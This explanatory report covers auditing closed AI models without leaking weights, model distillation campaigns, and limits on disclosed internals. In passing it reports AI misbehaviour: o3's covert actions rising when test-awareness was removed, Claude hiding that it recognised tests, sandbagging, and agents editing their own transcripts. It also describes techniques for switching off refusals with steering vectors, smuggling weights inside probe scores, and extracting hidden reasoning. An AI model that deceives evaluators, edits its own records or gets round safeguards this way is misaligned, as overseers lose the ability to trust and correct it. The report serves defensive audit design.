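An auditor rarely needs to keep raw activations. Using a lie detector, for example, means computing hidden states, multiplying them by the detector's own weights and reading the resulting score, all of which can happen on the developer's servers. The developer can release the score without the hidden states, and can decide separately whether to release the detector.

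Casper and colleagues rely on this separation when they propose "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors run any process on a model except copying its parameters. Whether a developer can prevent copying depends on what leaves its servers.

The table ranks results from least to most revealing about the weights. The sizes are calculated for a model with LLaMA 7B's dimensions and tools with a dictionary of 65,536 features per layer, though real tools vary in size.

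| Result | Size | What it reveals about the weights | What else it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe's accuracy on 1,000 replies | One number | Almost nothing | Whether the probe can detect a behaviour |
| Ten feature labels | A few dozen words | Almost nothing | Subjects in the text, which may be private |
| A steering experiment reported as text | Replies or percentages | Almost nothing | Which changes weaken the safeguards |
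| An attribution graph (a diagram of how features influenced each other and the answer) with 200 features and 2,000 connections | About 2,200 numbers | A small sample of connection strengths | How the model arrives at a refusal |
| A probe or steering vector | 4,096 numbers | One direction among the hidden states | A way to switch off a safeguard, for anyone who can edit activations |
| A sparse autoencoder for one layer | 537 million numbers | Which hidden states tend to occur | A key for interpreting other activations |
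| A transcoder (a network trained to imitate a layer's feedforward part) | 537 million numbers | Roughly what that part computes | The features that part uses |
| A natural language autoencoder (two models that translate activations into text and back) | Up to 13 billion numbers | Nearly everything | The model's abilities |

### Scores, labels and vectors

A probe's accuracy on 1,000 replies can take only 1,001 values, so it carries about 10 bits of information, less than a single weight stored in 16 bits. Scores for individual tokens reveal more, especially if the auditor chose the probe. If the hidden state is (3, −1) and the probe's weights are (2, 1), the score is 5. An auditor who doesn't know the weights learns little from this score, but one who supplied them knows that 2x + y = 5, where x and y are the two hidden numbers. A second probe with weights (1, 0) then gives x = 3, so y must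 be −1. In the same way, an auditor could work out a hidden state of 4,096 numbers from the scores of 4,096 suitably chosen probes.

Ten labels from a dictionary of 65,536 features carry at most 160 bits, as much as ten 16-bit weights. But labels such as "cancer diagnosis" and "custody dispute" could reveal what a customer's conversation was about.

The results of steering experiments can also be very brief. In one experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. In a similar test, Anthropic suppressed internal vectors related to evaluation awareness in its own models and found that some kinds of misbehaviour increased. An auditor could report the results of either experiment as a few percentages.

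Even small results can help people get around safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters may learn bypass strategies that would help attackers if leaked. A one-sentence description of a filter's weakness could be more useful to a criminal than a million weights, so developers need to review findings for potential misuse as well as for what they reveal about the model.

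In a common kind of attribution graph, the number on each connection is the source feature's activation on that prompt multiplied by a connection strength. If the connection doesn't pass through attention, this strength is the same for every prompt, so an auditor with enough graphs could gradually compile a list of strengths. But any two layers have about 4.3 billion possible connections between their features, and a graph of the size in the table covers at most 2,000. Even a complete list would describe the tool's approximation of the model, not the model's own weights.

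Researchers often make a steering vector by averaging the hidden states from prompts that have some property and subtracting the average from prompts that don't. One such vector doesn't determine any weights, but averaging doesn't protect the weights if an auditor can export many. For example, a hidden unit with weights of 2 and 3 computes sums of 5 and 8 from the hidden states (1, 1) and (1, 2). From their average, (1, 1.5), it computes 6.5, which is the average of the two sums. An auditor who exported 4,096 independent averages of a matrix's inputs, along with the matching averages of its outputs, could solve for the matrix as easily as with raw activations.

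Customers can't use a vector that suppresses refusals, because they can't edit hidden states, but anyone who stole the weights could use it immediately. A developer could let auditors steer the model with such vectors without giving them copies, by offering a setting with a few strengths and returning only the model's replies.

### Tools that contain part of the model

A sparse autoencoder of this size has more than twice as many weights as the layer it describes, which has 202 million. But it can't replace the layer, because it takes a hidden state and returns only an approximation of that same state. Its weights therefore record which patterns tend to occur, not how the model computes them.

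Releasing the autoencoder makes later results more revealing. Suppose 50 features are active for one token, and the auditor receives each feature's index in the dictionary and its strength. These 100 numbers are only a short description unless the auditor also has the autoencoder's weights. In that case, the auditor can multiply each feature's vector by its strength and add up the results to approximate the full hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The approximation errors would make it harder to solve for the model's weights, and collecting more data wouldn't remove the errors entirely, because they aren't random.

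A transcoder reveals more because it is a rough functional copy of a layer's feedforward part. It takes the same input and predicts what that part will add to the hidden state. The feedforward parts hold about 4.3 billion of LLaMA 7B's 6.7 billion weights, so a full set of 32 transcoders would approximate nearly two-thirds of the model. Someone who had the set would still need the attention parts, the embedding and the output layer, and errors from early layers would carry over into later ones. Even so, a developer should treat exporting a full set as a partial release.

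Natural language autoencoders show most clearly how using a tool differs from exporting it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into a written description and another that tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the model under study, so a developer that exported either would be handing over a retrained version of its own model.

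The descriptions are just text, and they can be useful to an auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used them before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model had recognized tests without saying so. Apollo Research cites a result in which 16% of descriptions showed such signs even though the model never wrote that it was being tested. But an auditor who also had the second model could turn each description back into an approximate activation.

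### Running the auditor's code beside the model

Researchers already use a system that keeps models on a server and returns chosen results. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts. NNsight is a programming tool for experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that runs these experiments on large open-weight models.

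In the 2024 design, the researcher writes code that reads or changes the model's internal values. NNsight converts this code into a list of operations and sends the list to the server, which carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher has marked with the command "save".

One of their examples sets three hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B to 10, which makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher needs only the most likely next token, but the example saves the model's entire output, about 128,000 logits for each position in the prompt. Choosing the token on the server would have reduced this to a single token. On the package page for *nnsight* (version 0.8.4, November 2026), one example has the server apply the output layer to a middle layer's hidden state and return one token, "Paris". Another returns GPT-2's hidden states for ten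 tokens, or 7,680 numbers.

Returning less data is also faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that sends hidden states to the researcher's computer for editing and back again. The two systems took similar amounts of time for ordinary use, but NDIF was much faster for experiments that changed the internals, because its server could both edit the hidden states and calculate the final measurement.

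NDIF's safeguards stop one researcher's changes from affecting another's work, for example by giving users a copy of the parameters instead of the originals. They don't keep the parameters secret, since a copy contains the same numbers, and the project's page, *NNsight and NDIF*, lists access to model parameters as a feature. This does no harm when the weights are already public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adapt the system to closed models, but they would have to remove this feature and restrict what researchers can save.

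### Why free choice of code defeats labels on the output

Restricting the output to "scores" doesn't prevent weights from leaking if the auditor writes the code that produces the scores. Suppose a probe's accuracy is 0.87 and one of the model's weights is 0.0213. The code could return 0.870213, which looks like an accuracy with six decimal places but contains the weight in its last four digits. A 200-character label that uses a set of 64 characters can hold 75 weights of 16 bits each. Even a yes-or-no answer can carry one bit of a weight.

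De facto white-box access is defined as letting auditors run any process on a model without giving them its parameters. But one such process is writing the parameters into the results, so the developer must restrict either the processes auditors can run or the results they can see.

Allowing only approved mathematical operations helps protect the server from hacking, but doesn't stop an auditor from hiding the model's weights in scores. NNsight supports 217 basic operations, and hiding a weight takes only a few, such as multiplication, addition and rounding. Reviewing the code catches only the obvious cases. A probe with a weight of 1 for one hidden number and 0 for all the others plainly reads that number. But 4,096 ordinary-looking probes reveal as much as 4,096 of these if their weights are linearly independent, because the auditor can solve the equations afterwards. Aircloak had the same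 difficulty with Diffix, where banning one way of choosing groups left others open.

The size of the output is easier to control. At 75 weights per label, an auditor would need about 89 million labels to copy LLaMA 7B. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposes limiting outgoing data so tightly that copying a very large model would take months or years, even using all users' combined bandwidth. He thinks this is practical because researchers who do their calculations on the server need to download very little. But such a limit protects only against copying at that scale. It wouldn't stop someone from leaking a way around a safeguard, because a few hundred characters are enough to describe one.

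### Fixed menus and what they miss

With a fixed menu, the developer writes the code and the auditor chooses from a set of options. One option might train a probe on the auditor's labelled examples and return its accuracy to the nearest percent. Another might run a list of prompts at a chosen steering strength and return the replies. The auditor can no longer place arbitrary values in the output, but still has some influence over what a probe measures by choosing the examples.

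A menu of tests limits auditors to those somebody anticipated. In the sandbagging game, for example, a menu that returned one score per reply would have ruled out the token-by-token check that might have led the blue team to trust its warnings about Cedar. Methods also change quickly. A menu agreed in January 2026 could not have included natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May. A developer that writes the menu also decides, perhaps unintentionally, which of its model's faults outsiders can find.

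Running tests on the developer's machines also exposes the auditor's methods. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes cases where each side needs information the other wants to keep private. If a developer can read an auditor's prompts and probe examples, it could train the next model to pass that test. This risk exists whether auditors write their own code or choose tests from a menu, but their own code reveals more about how they think.

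A workable compromise is to let auditors propose new tests during the audit, with both sides agreeing on the form and precision of the output before each test runs. The developer would have to respond quickly, since a refusal or a long delay could block an inconvenient test as effectively as leaving it off a list of approved tests.

### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Auditors can also fine-tune a model without holding its weights. OpenAI's earlier training services let customers submit data, which OpenAI trained on using its own method. Tinker, which the company Thinking Machines released in 2025, is more flexible. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* explains that users build their own training methods from a few operations: create an adapter, compute gradients for examples and an objective they choose, update the adapter, and sample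 text from the result. Tinker works with open-weight models, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025).

An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a pair of thin matrices. The server multiplies them together and adds the result to one of the model's weight matrices. Training changes only the adapter. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in LLaMA has about 17 million numbers, while an adapter for it with an inner width of 16 has 131,072. Adapters for every matrix in every layer would have about 40 million numbers, or 0.6% of the model's total.

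Tinker lets users download the adapter. Allowing this with a secret model would be a mistake, because the error signal *g* and the input *x* in a single token's weight gradient both pass into the adapter during training. In the usual setup, one of the adapter's two matrices starts at zero. After one step of the simplest training rule on one token, every column of that matrix is a multiple of *g*. After a second step, the rows of the other matrix have changed by multiples of *x*. An auditor who downloaded the adapter after each step would therefore export activations and error signals. More complex training rules would partly obscure these values, and training on many examples would mix them.

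Auditors seldom need the adapter, because the finding is usually a comparison of test scores before and after training. They also don't need much freedom in how they train, since a few examples were enough to expose Cedar and to recover unlearned knowledge. A service that accepts examples, trains the model with a standard method and returns test results would be enough for much of this work.

The retrained model can be dangerous even if it stays on the server. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use a version that no longer refuses requests to help with a cyberattack. Redwood Research adds that users might train a model to misbehave in ways that monitoring doesn't catch, and considers it unclear whether anyone can prevent or detect this. The developer should log every use of the retrained version and delete it when the audit ends.

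Redwood Research thinks most research inside AI companies could go through a hosted fine-tuning interface like Tinker's. It names interpretability as the main kind of work on the strongest models that still requires more detailed access to the weights, so hosted fine-tuning can't replace tools that give that access.

### What outsiders have done with closed models

There are few public cases of outsiders using any of these tools on a closed frontier model. In similar work on o3, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the model's written reasoning rather than its activations. Anthropic's own staff produced the published findings from probes, steering vectors and natural language autoencoders on Claude.

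Outside researchers mostly develop interpretability tools on open models, and often on weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 covered models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in relied on about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The agents had looked for ways to edit their own transcripts and had edited parts of about 7% of those METR checked, so activations might have provided evidence they had not altered. But access wasn't the only obstacle. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Henry also cites, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle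 with large models carrying out long tasks.

Developers themselves are using the tools more. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now investigates real incidents, including one during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute ran the tests, but Anthropic's team did the internal analysis and published its findings.

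Outside evaluators gained more access in the autumn of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". The evaluators publish evidence and conclusions, but much of the underlying material stays confidential.

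METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early result of its closer access, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It did not concern interpretability. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster.

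## Copying what a model can do without recovering its weights

Anthropic withheld that evidence because rivals might learn from it, but they can also learn from the answers Anthropic sells. They can use distillation to turn those answers into a functional copy of its model. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that a copier can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. Distillation also has legitimate uses. Black Forest Labs used it to make smaller versions of its own image generator.

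### What a student learns from each token

Researchers call the original model the teacher and the copy the student. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the student's predictions fit the teacher's output.

If the copier has only text, the loss for one answer is

loss from text = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is the token the teacher generated at position *t*, and *q*(*y*ₜ) is the probability the student assigned to that token given all the tokens before it.

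The formula is the same for a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, but the sum also includes the reasoning tokens. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. A student trained only on the answer, 408, has to learn a method without being shown one. If the training data also includes the trace, the student can learn three easier steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408.

If the copier has the teacher's logits, it can convert them into probabilities *p*ᵢ and train the student to match the whole list:

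loss from logits = Σₜ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

This is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position. A made-up example with four possible words after "The doctor told her to" shows why the list is more useful for training than a single word. The last two columns show how far training pushes each of the student's logits, before scaling by the step size.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from the full list | Push if the teacher wrote "wait" |
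|---|---|---|---|---|
| rest | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| wait | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | +0.70 |
| sit | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| run | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

The student gives "rest" too low a probability. Training on the full list of probabilities raises it, while training on the single word "wait" lowers it further. Over many samples, the updates from single words average out to the update from the full list, but they are much noisier. To estimate the 5% chance of "run" with a typical error of half a percentage point, a copier would need about 1,900 sampled words at this one position.

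In practice the saving is much smaller than that, because the student also learns from similar passages and the noise averages out across them. When the teacher gives one next word nearly all the probability, as it often does in the middle of a line of code, the student learns nearly as much from that word as from the list.

### Learning a model from logit queries

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty studied whether someone who can request a language model's logits could provably learn the entire model. They built large tables from open models such as OLMo 7B. Each row is the beginning of a text, and each column is a possible continuation plus a candidate for the next token. Each entry is the logit the model gives that token after that beginning and continuation. A complete row would contain everything needed to continue that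 beginning.

The tables had approximately low rank, meaning each row is close to a weighted sum of a limited set of other rows. The output layer doesn't explain this, since it restricts only the scores for a single next token. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged early. The approximation was about as good for a whole table as for parts with a sixteenth of the entries, which suggests it would hold for much larger tables too.

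The researchers used this structure to continue a prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. The continuations were coherent, and their probabilities were closer to the model's own than the probabilities from earlier stages of its training were. The researchers note that this method could get around filters that block certain prompts. A developer that gave auditors logits only for approved prompts might still reveal something about how its model would answer other prompts.

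Their second paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, proves that an algorithm can learn to imitate any model whose tables are close enough to low rank. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length. The copy represents a prompt as a weighted sum of reference prompts and updates the coefficients after every token, so it needn't be a transformer.

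Text alone can't support such a guarantee. Even a model of rank 2 can follow a rule called noisy parity, in which a token shows, with occasional errors, whether a secret selection of earlier bits contains an even number of ones. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can learn this rule from samples.

Real models don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires the approximation error to fall at least as fast as 1/*d*^*C*, where *d* is the rank and *C* is a sufficiently large constant. When the researchers measured a small OLMo model, the error fell roughly as 1/*d*^0.1, and at that rate halving it takes 1,024 times the rank. The copy would also be huge. Written out in full, a copy with rank 4,000 and LLaMA 7B's vocabulary would need at least 32,000 matrices of 16 million numbers each, or 76 times as many numbers as LLaMA 7B has weights.

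A simplified version of the algorithm learned from a tiny model trained on children's stories and produced readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". The theorem is a good reason to treat logits as more revealing than text, but ordinary distillation is still the practical way to copy a large model.

### What hidden reasoning is worth to a copier

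Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling* that long reasoning traces make distillation easier. Developers have therefore begun to hide these traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes "protected reasoning" as the model's internal record of working through a task, and warns that it can reveal information withheld from the final answer.

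Anthropic measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). The student trained on full reasoning therefore failed about 30% fewer tasks. OpenAI found a similar advantage in coding and defensive security, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). The advantage persisted after a light round of reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

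In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) are less confident that hiding the traces helps. They report that with further reinforcement learning, data easily available from current interfaces improved a student's reasoning as much as complete hidden traces did. They object that developers usually test defences immediately after distillation, which assumes that copiers won't train the student further.

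Both results could be right. OpenAI compared exact traces with high-level summaries and added little further training, whereas Javaheri and colleagues warn about any defence that lets a copier reconstruct approximate traces. If extra training can close the gap between summaries and exact traces, hiding the reasoning means a copier has to train more, but it doesn't prevent copying. All these tests compare kinds of text, so they don't measure how much token scores or activations would help someone copy a frontier model.

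### What developers reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They mainly targeted Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools, and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out multi-step tasks). DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out reasoning that could have led to finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

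OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) described much larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million |
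| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude's interface returned in place of the raw reasoning, then opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text. Both companies also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers.

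In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further than Anthropic. They named six companies and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability the copiers gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. By Anthropic's own account, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Anthropic also has a stake, since it presents the campaigns as a reason for the chip export controls it has long supported.

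Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects to treating distillation itself as an attack. It describes the practice as an industry standard and says that most startups and less wealthy research groups have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini. It argues that the Chinese companies' offence was getting around the intended use of the interface to obtain reasoning the developer had chosen to hide.

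Developers have since tightened their defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers obtained 90% to 99% less data under new methods. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Distillers are paying customers, though, and 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. O’Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning also hurts honest customers, because that reasoning is often the first sign that an automated task is going wrong.

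### Audits compared with distillation campaigns

Most audits involve far fewer exchanges. Goyal and colleagues trained their best lie detectors on 3,000 replies, and the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about 1,300 transcripts. A large automated audit might run 50 tests of 1,000 prompts each, with every prompt repeated ten times, for a total of 500,000 exchanges. Alibaba collected about that many every four hours at its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

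Still, 500,000 is more than three times the number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on the copier's computing power and how many outputs it obtains. Anthropic's experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. The text from a large audit could therefore help a copier.

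The better reason not to worry about this text is that anyone can buy it. A company that can open thousands of accounts has little need to steal ordinary answers from an auditor. For a model already on sale, the developer should judge an auditor's access by what it adds to a customer's:

| What the auditor receives | Whether customers get it | What it adds for a copier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers from a model on sale | Yes, in much larger amounts | Almost nothing |
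| Raw reasoning | Usually summaries at most | A better student, or a cheaper one |
| Full logits | Rarely | Less noise per token, and the output layer |
| Final hidden states alone | No | A training target similar to full logits |
| Unrestricted activations from every layer | No | Possibly the weights themselves |

Hidden states can serve as a training target too. The copier adds a term to the loss that measures the distance between the teacher's hidden state and the student's, after a matrix has converted one width to the other:

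loss from hidden states = Σₜ ‖*Ah*(student) − *h*(teacher)‖²

Last-layer activations should add little for a copier who already has full logits, which contain nearly as much information. A copier with unrestricted activations from inside every layer could solve for the weights directly and would hardly need distillation.

### Where the comparison with customers fails

Charnock and colleagues include raw chains of thought in their lowest access level. For a developer worried about copying, though, a million complete reasoning traces may be a greater risk than a few activation scores. METR already reads raw reasoning at four companies. How much such access adds to the risk of copying depends on who is right about reinforcement learning. If copiers can do as well with data from ordinary accounts, an auditor's transcripts would help them only modestly.

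The comparison also doesn't hold for models that a developer hasn't released. Customers get no answers from these models, so every answer an auditor keeps is extra exposure, even without any internals. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's new model suggests that copiers highly value the latest abilities. For most models the difference disappears when they go on sale, but it remains for models the developer never sells.

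Versions of a model without refusals can supply answers that no customer can buy. Zhipu tried to distil hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to models whose safeguards it thought were weaker. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its Fable and Mythos-class models were involved in only one distillation case over eight months. An auditor who measures hacking ability with the safeguards off would collect the worked solutions that Zhipu couldn't get. A few thousand of these could matter more than millions of ordinary coding answers, so the developer should protect them as closely as it protects the model's internals.

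Refusals are only a partial barrier, however. Anthropic found that distillation can help a student model reach dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. The student does not acquire the original model's safeguards.

Defences against copying can also interfere with audits. Anthropic looks for large numbers of repetitive prompts concentrated on a few abilities, and a standard test of dangerous abilities looks much the same. The security agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation. Savani and colleagues propose changing a model's token probabilities so that its reasoning traces make poor training data. An auditor who unknowingly received such output would not be testing the normal model. Developers therefore need to exempt auditors' accounts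 from these measures. But distillers already use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and an exempt account would be more valuable to them than an ordinary one.

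## How a limit on disclosed internals could be set

An account that the usual defences don't cover needs its own limit. Statistical agencies have long limited what they publish, but they were protecting a different kind of secret, and only some of their methods apply to a model's weights.

### Where the comparison with a census breaks down

Differential privacy hides each person's record while letting an agency publish facts about the whole population. Abowd and colleagues give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where anyone can infer that a resident is probably White because 96.7% of residents identified as White in the 2020 census.

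An auditor also wants facts about the whole, but the whole model is what the developer wants to keep secret. The developer could try to adapt the definition by hiding the difference between two models that differ in a single weight. That would protect each weight but not the model, since a copy whose weights are all slightly wrong can work nearly as well as the original. Hiding the difference between any two models would also hide what the auditor is looking for. With an ε of about 0.69, as in the example of Ana's block, no finding could be more than twice as likely for one model as for another. A test that caught 90% of the models that underperform on purpose would have to flag at least 45% of the honest ones.

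Differential privacy also has a short record in official statistics. *Big data, differential privacy, and national statistical organisations* (2026) notes that comparatively little research has examined its use in typical cases, with the United States census as the exception.

The difference in size favours the developer, however. The tables that Abowd and colleagues used contain 5.0 billion independent statistics about 308.7 million people, or about 16 per person. An auditor who receives 10,000 scores from LLaMA 7B has one for every 670,000 weights. A budget may therefore still be useful for models, provided the developer measures something other than privacy loss.

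### Counting equations and bits

The simplest measure compares the number of independent equations an auditor has received with the number of unknown weights. Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026) show in *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates* that independence matters more than quantity. Repeating a question only averages out the noise, while a question that combines the unknowns in a new way can reveal information that repetition would not.

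Suppose a model has two secret weights, and each reading an auditor takes contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 readings of the weights' sum, the auditor knows the sum to within about 0.1 but can't tell how it divides between the two. A single reading of their difference then gives each weight to within about 0.5.

A quantity called Fisher information captures this. If each reading is a weighted sum of the unknowns, with multipliers *a* and noise of standard deviation σ, then

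information = Σ *aa*ᵀ/σ²

In the example, 100 readings of the sum give a total of 200 in the direction of the sum and 0 in the direction of the difference. The extra reading raises the total in the direction of the difference from 0 to 2. A developer could count the directions whose total has passed some threshold, instead of counting answers.

Zhang and colleagues developed this measure for databases and stress that it doesn't guarantee protection against every attacker. Applying it to weights is an extrapolation, but the mathematics suits a matrix whose inputs and outputs an auditor can see. If all the outputs have the same noise, every row of the matrix has the same Fisher information. For a matrix that reads LLaMA 7B's hidden states, a single 4,096 by 4,096 table would therefore be enough to track which directions the auditor had covered.

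Counting the bits disclosed requires fewer assumptions. Someone who receives *n* bits can tell apart at most 2ⁿ possible models, however they analyze them. The developer should compare *n* with the size in bits of the smallest file that would still be useful to a thief. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it briefly. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 1.6%. At the same rate, LLaMA 7B would shrink from 107 billion bits to 7.7 billion, or about one gigabyte.

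This measure exaggerates the danger of ordinary text. A large automated audit with 500,000 replies of 500 tokens each could produce 3.7 billion bits, about half the size of the compressed model, but would reveal little about the weights unless someone had hidden data in the replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for hidden data that runs the model again and measures how likely it was to choose the same words. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this check cut the amount of data an attacker could smuggle out by a factor of more than 200.

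### Asking what a copier could build

The census study's solution variability is closer to what a developer wants to know. Applied here, it measures how different two models could be if both fit everything the auditor has seen. For a single matrix, this can be calculated from the equations. If an auditor knows only that a hidden unit computes 5 from the hidden state (1, 1), its weights could be 2 and 3, or 5 and 0, or 100 and −95. But Abowd and colleagues point out that variability protects a secret only if the attacker can't choose between the solutions. Trained weights are usually small, so an attacker would rule out 100 and −95.

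High variability is too easy to find for a whole model. The developer could change its model's answers on one subject that the audit never touched, and the altered model would fit everything the auditor saw and still behave quite differently. Low variability would therefore be a serious warning, but high variability would offer little reassurance, because a copier looks for a likely model, not the most unusual one that fits.

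A developer can test what a copier could do in practice by running a trial extraction. One team of its staff would train a copy from a public model, using only what customers can buy. A second team would start from the same public model and also use everything the proposed audit would disclose. Comparing the two copies would give an estimate of how much the audit would help a copier.

The result would depend on the methods the teams used. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, used six methods to copy Llama 3.3 70B into a smaller model with 1,000 queries each. The copies' average accuracy ranged from 55.8% to 61.1%. One of the most accurate copies had the least similar wording to the original, so a trial should measure ability and resemblance separately. More queries didn't reliably improve accuracy, which fell sharply with one method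 when the number of queries rose from 1,000 to 10,000.

The choice of student also affects how much extra data appears to help. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) found that a student that already had some mathematical skill gained 9.8 percentage points on a maths test from 100 examples, and no more from 900. A weaker student gained 7.5 points from 1,000 examples and 15.9 from 10,000. A developer that tested only the first student might conclude that extra data was harmless.

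A trial shows what one team managed, and a better team might do more. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, conclude that current theory can't say how much anyone could extract. Some formulas do offer a limit. According to *OML* (2024), a provider must keep the number of answers, *N*, below

*N* < *c*(*d* + log(1/δ))/ε²

Here *d* measures the model's complexity, ε is the copy's error, δ is a probability of failure and *c* is a constant. If *d* is about the number of weights and *c* is about 1, an error of 10% would allow 670 billion answers from LLaMA 7B. That is more than 4,000 times the number of exchanges in Alibaba's campaign. The limit is so high because the formula does not account for the advantage a copier gains by starting with a capable public model.

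### A budget for a model with 7 billion parameters

Suppose an auditor collects 10,000 replies of 500 tokens each from LLaMA 7B. The table compares three plans for what else the auditor receives. The middle plan uses summaries like those in Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors, which averaged hidden states over each reply and compressed the result. The figures are calculated from the model's dimensions, not measured. The calculation uses 10 bits for a probe score and 16 bits for any other number.

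| | Probe scores | Layer summaries | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor receives | One score per reply | 256 numbers per layer for each reply | Every activation for every token |
| Numbers disclosed | 10,000 | 82 million | Over 5 trillion |
| Equations compared with unknown weights | At most 0.00015% | At most 1.2% | Enough to solve for 96% of the weights after 23 replies |
| Bits disclosed | 100,000 | 1.3 billion | Over 80 trillion |
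| Bits compared with the compressed model | 0.001% | 17% | Over 10,000 times its size |

Giving the auditor full activations would amount to releasing the weights almost at once. The probe scores contain a negligible amount of information, since even the text of the replies contains up to 75 million bits, 750 times as many as the scores.

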